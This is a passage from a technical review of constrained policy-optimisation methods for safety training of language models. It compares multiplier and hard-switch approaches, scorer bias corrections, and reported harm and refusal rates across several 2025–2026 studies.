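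To test this explanation, Han distorted the probabilities from another scorer, Jev, without changing how it ranked the answers. When the distortion inflated the probabilities, both multipliers rose to their cap of 10. When it deflated them, the multipliers fell to zero, the limits had no effect, and harm was 12.2%, compared with 7.5% for the undistorted scores. The same pattern appeared in all three training runs of each version.

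On harmful requests, raising the multiplier λ does not change the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its effect. The combined reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the estimated probability that the answer is harmful. If two answers have p = 0.2 and p = 0.6, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 with λ = 0, and 0 and −2 with λ = 4. Their advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) had proposed to remedy this by standardising the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. Han combined this with a correction for the bias. He labelled a few hundred training answers with a stronger model and fitted a curve that converts the scorer's probabilities into realistic rates without reversing their order. The table gives the average share of harmful answers to 1,037 adversarial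 prompts over three runs.

| Version | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% |
| Limits with corrected scores, but the multiplier cancels | 10.2% |
| Limits with a working multiplier, but biased scores | 7.6% |
| Limits with both repairs | 4.8% |

Neither repair was enough alone. With both, the model still refused at most 2% of 400 harmless requests. On HADES, a set of attacks that hide harmful intent in images and were not used in training, harm fell from 28.9% to 12.8%.

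The results don't directly show whether the model kept to its limits, because the limits applied to training prompts that Han had selected for difficulty. Even standard GRPO was below 10% on the test prompts. The model that judged the test answers had also labelled the data for the correction, but a correction based on another model's labels worked almost as well.

The scorer's bias would also affect a hard switch, as a biased cost critic does in robotics. With the refusal scorer, the switch would probably never leave recovery, because the estimated refusal rate would be about 16% even for a model that refused nothing. If every recovery step corrected refusals, training would teach the model never to refuse and would ignore both helpfulness and harm, whereas Han's multiplier left some weight on harm. A tolerance helps with false alarms from noise, but here it would have to exceed 0.06 just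 to offset the bias.

A hard switch has no multiplier, so the cancellation would not affect it, but standardisation would still distort the recovery steps. Two answers with harm probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 would get advantages as large as two with 0.1 and 0.9, so much of a recovery step's update could come from answers that were already safe.

Constraints may also be too weak in longer tasks. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a doctor's practice in which a model questions patients, orders tests, and treats them or refers them to a specialist. Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed patients most accurately but failed to refer 67% of those who needed a referral. Constrained GRPO worked better than training without constraints, but safety failures remained far too common for clinical use.

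### Hard switching in language models

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model using a hard switch with harm as the cost, so the robotics results on switching have not been shown to carry over to safety training for language models.

The closest test is in *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which adapted CRPO to shorten the reasoning that models write before answering maths questions. If accuracy on a batch falls too far below the original model's, the next update optimises only for accuracy. Otherwise, it optimises only for brevity.

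On two standard maths tests, this switch shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers from an average of 3,428 tokens to 2,550, while accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 84.5%. A primal-dual method cut the length to 2,461 tokens, but accuracy fell to 82.3%. Adding a second stage to the switching method, which trained for accuracy under a limit on length, raised accuracy to 85.4%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the two-stage version cut the length by 45% but still lost 2.8 percentage points of accuracy.

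These results show that a hard switch can train a language model, but accuracy is an easier constraint than harm. A program can check a maths answer exactly, which avoids the scorer bias that Han found. Wrong answers are also common enough to provide a clear training signal. The original model meets the constraint by definition, so training starts with the constraint satisfied. By contrast, more than half of Alpaca's answers were unsafe before safety training, so a hard switch would have started with a period of recovery alone.

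Experiments that train on safety alone suggest that such a period could make a model less helpful. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used GRPO with only a safety judge's probability as the reward. Attacks on a Llama model succeeded much less often, but all 15 saved versions of the model were less helpful than the original. When the reward also included helpfulness on harmless and general prompts, Llama became more helpful than the original, though a Qwen model did not. In three of four runs with this combined reward, attacks succeeded no more often than with the safety reward alone. As with the robots, updates that served both aims avoided much of the loss.

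Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to keep safety updates from damaging skills such as maths and coding. They record the model's internal activity on general tasks, then remove from each safety gradient the part that would change how the model processes that activity. They report better safety than existing methods on seven benchmarks, with almost no loss on seven tests of general ability. A recovery step with this projection would do less damage to general ability, but it would also reverse the strict ranking by putting general ability ahead of safety. If every way of making the model safer affected general ability, the projected update would be zero and the model would stay unsafe.
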